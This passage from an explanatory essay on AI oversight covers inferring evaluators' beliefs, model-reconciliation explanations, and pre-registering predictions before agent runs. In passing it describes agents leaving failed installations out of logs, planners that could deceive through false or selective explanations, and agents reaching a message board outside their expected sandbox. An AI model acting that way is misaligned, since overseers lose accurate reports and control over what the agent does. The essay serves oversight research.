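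Developers could apply this method to evaluators by giving them logs from installations with known outcomes and paying them for correct judgments. If the evaluators regularly treated blank logs as successes, that would reveal a belief they might never have stated. But the method works only if there is a limited set of possible beliefs to search. In tasks with continuous states, Reddy and colleagues used at most seven adjustable quantities, and they assumed the person's beliefs stayed the same. An evaluator's beliefs about a computer network could be wrong in far more ways, and may change as the evaluator gains experience.

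### Correcting the observer's model

When a system knows how an observer's beliefs differ from its own, it can explain its plan by correcting those beliefs. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan et al., 2017) describes a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may fall over. A person who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block and drive off, so tucking in the arm seems like a wasted step.

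The robot searches for the smallest set of corrections that would make its plan the best one in the person's model. Here, it needs to make just one correction, that it can move only with its arm tucked in. But the person still doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. If they later learn that the torso must be down for the robot to move, they will think the plan is missing a step. A slightly longer explanation that includes both facts about the torso prevents this.

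In computer tests on three standard planning problems, the shortest explanations sometimes included only about a fifth of the differences between the two models. On one set of problems, finding the shortest explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models had three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they had ten.

In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with people in a mock rescue operation. In one study, 22 participants explained a robot's route to a teammate with an outdated map. Those who could give as much information as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps, while those asked to give as little as possible mostly chose the minimal explanations the theory recommends. In another study, 27 participants judged whether a robot's route was the best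 one and could ask for corrections to their map. Those who asked judged the routes correctly in the large majority of cases.

These results show that people can use accurate corrections, but not that they would notice a false one, because every correction matched the robot's map and every plan could be carried out. In the 2017 paper, the robot may offer only corrections it considers true. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that without this rule, a planner could deliberately deceive people with explanations it knows are false.

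An honest explanation can also leave an overseer with dangerous false beliefs, because it corrects only those that keep the overseer from seeing why the plan is best for the stated goal. If the plan sends data to an outside server and the goal doesn't mention data, the explanation may leave this out. The agent can also be wrong. Claude Mythos 5 treated the live internet as a simulation, and correcting an overseer's beliefs to match would have made them less accurate. Overseers should therefore ask for every difference between their beliefs and the agent's that affects people or systems outside the task, and check the agent's corrections against other records.

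The 2017 method also assumes that the system already knows the person's model, and later researchers have tried to relax this:

- *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations that work for several possible models when nobody knows which one the person has.
- In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a language model uses the person's question to predict how their beliefs differ from the robot's.
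- *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue that can correct both sides. It starts when the person interrupts, or when they do something that the robot did not expect.

The two-way approach suits oversight best, because either the agent or the overseer may be mistaken. However, a similar proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) covers only beliefs that are correct but incomplete, and many of the beliefs behind the 2026 incidents were false.

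The choice of corrections also matters because, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations from a language model helped people judge plans more accurately but had little effect on their trust in the planner. An evaluator's stated trust is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation has corrected their beliefs.

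### Separating beliefs from values

An evaluator's choices depend on what they believe, what they value and how well they reason, and different combinations can produce the same choices. Suppose an evaluator compares a log that records a failed CUDA installation with one that doesn't mention CUDA, and prefers the second 73% of the time. Under the choice model used throughout the CUDA example, this means that

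β · (5 − (5 + r) · p_hide) = 1

where β is the evaluator's consistency and r is how much they mind hidden errors. Very different evaluators satisfy this equation.

| Evaluator | p_hide | r | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects hiding but doesn't mind it | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Is more trusting but minds hiding a lot | 40% | 5 | 1 |
| Minds hiding a little and chooses less consistently | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

More comparisons between the same two logs would not show which of these is correct. If the evaluator instead chose between an openly logged failure and a record of the agent's commands that makes the hiding obvious, their choice would depend on r and β but not on p_hide. Comparisons between outcomes with known values could then reveal β.

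Even this assumes that evaluators tend to choose what they value more. Someone who always chose what they valued less would behave exactly like someone with the opposite values. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), that behaviour alone cannot separate people's values from their errors in reasoning, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Reddy and colleagues treat mistaken beliefs about dynamics as one such reasoning error.

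Inferring beliefs is still possible under this result, but every method needs some information besides behaviour. Reddy and colleagues avoided the problem by using tasks with known goals, and their simulations show how much worse the results were when the goals were unknown. Lang and Forré assume the belief model is known, and Chakraborti and colleagues assume the observer's model is. Developers who have only the evaluator's scores therefore cannot use belief-aware training until they separately find out what the evaluator believes.

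### Writing predictions before a run

The simplest way to find out what evaluators believe is to ask them. This assumes that they know their beliefs and report them honestly, but comparing their answers with what happens can reveal some errors. Before a run, each evaluator can write down what they expect to happen, how confident they are, and which assumption the prediction depends on. They should do this separately so they don't influence each other.

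| Prediction | Assumption behind it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will contact only these four addresses | The sandbox blocks all other connections | A network log that the agent cannot change |
| The agent will change files only in its own folder | Runs do not share storage | File records from every machine |
| No successful run will take fewer than 50 steps | The task has no shortcut | The number of steps in each transcript |
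| If the installation log is blank, the package will work | The installer prints nothing when it succeeds | A separate test of the package |

After the run, someone other than the evaluators compares the predictions with the records. For each mismatch, the team identifies the assumption behind the prediction and tests it directly, because a faulty log or an unusual run can also cause a mismatch. If the assumption was wrong, they correct the inventory and review earlier scores that depended on it.

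Comparing evaluators' confidence with their accuracy can also show whether they are overconfident. If they are 95% sure of each of 40 independent predictions, about 2 should turn out wrong. If 8 do, overconfidence is a far better explanation than bad luck, which would produce at least that many errors less than once in 1,000 times. The team should then test more of the evaluators' beliefs, because this result doesn't identify which ones are false.

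The studies above support parts of this procedure, but none tested it as a whole. The Lunar Lander experiment suggests that mistaken expectations can leave a pattern in people's actions. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that people can correct some beliefs by watching. For example, someone who sees a robot drive through a corridor marked as blocked can work out that the corridor is clear. But organisations do not always correct their beliefs after a surprise. OpenAI did not when a team first saw its agents' message board, which is a reason to connect each surprise to a written assumption.

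Evaluators also hold beliefs they cannot put into words or have never thought about. Asking them for a complete list of what they expect can expose some of these. An evaluator who has never considered that agents might exchange messages won't think to rule it out. But if the evaluator lists every address they expect the agent to contact, a visit to a message board will contradict the list, even if nobody had thought about message boards.

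This works only if the records show what happened. An evaluator who predicts a blank log and gets one will not be surprised, even if the installation failed. Belief models have the same problem, because specifying λ requires knowing what really happened. Anthropic and its testing partner both believed the sandbox was offline, so a model of the evaluator's beliefs built by either company would have contained the same mistake.

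Developers need to check some outcomes directly, including those that nobody finds suspicious. If installation failed in 5% of the runs with blank logs, testing the package after 60 of those runs, chosen at random, gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.
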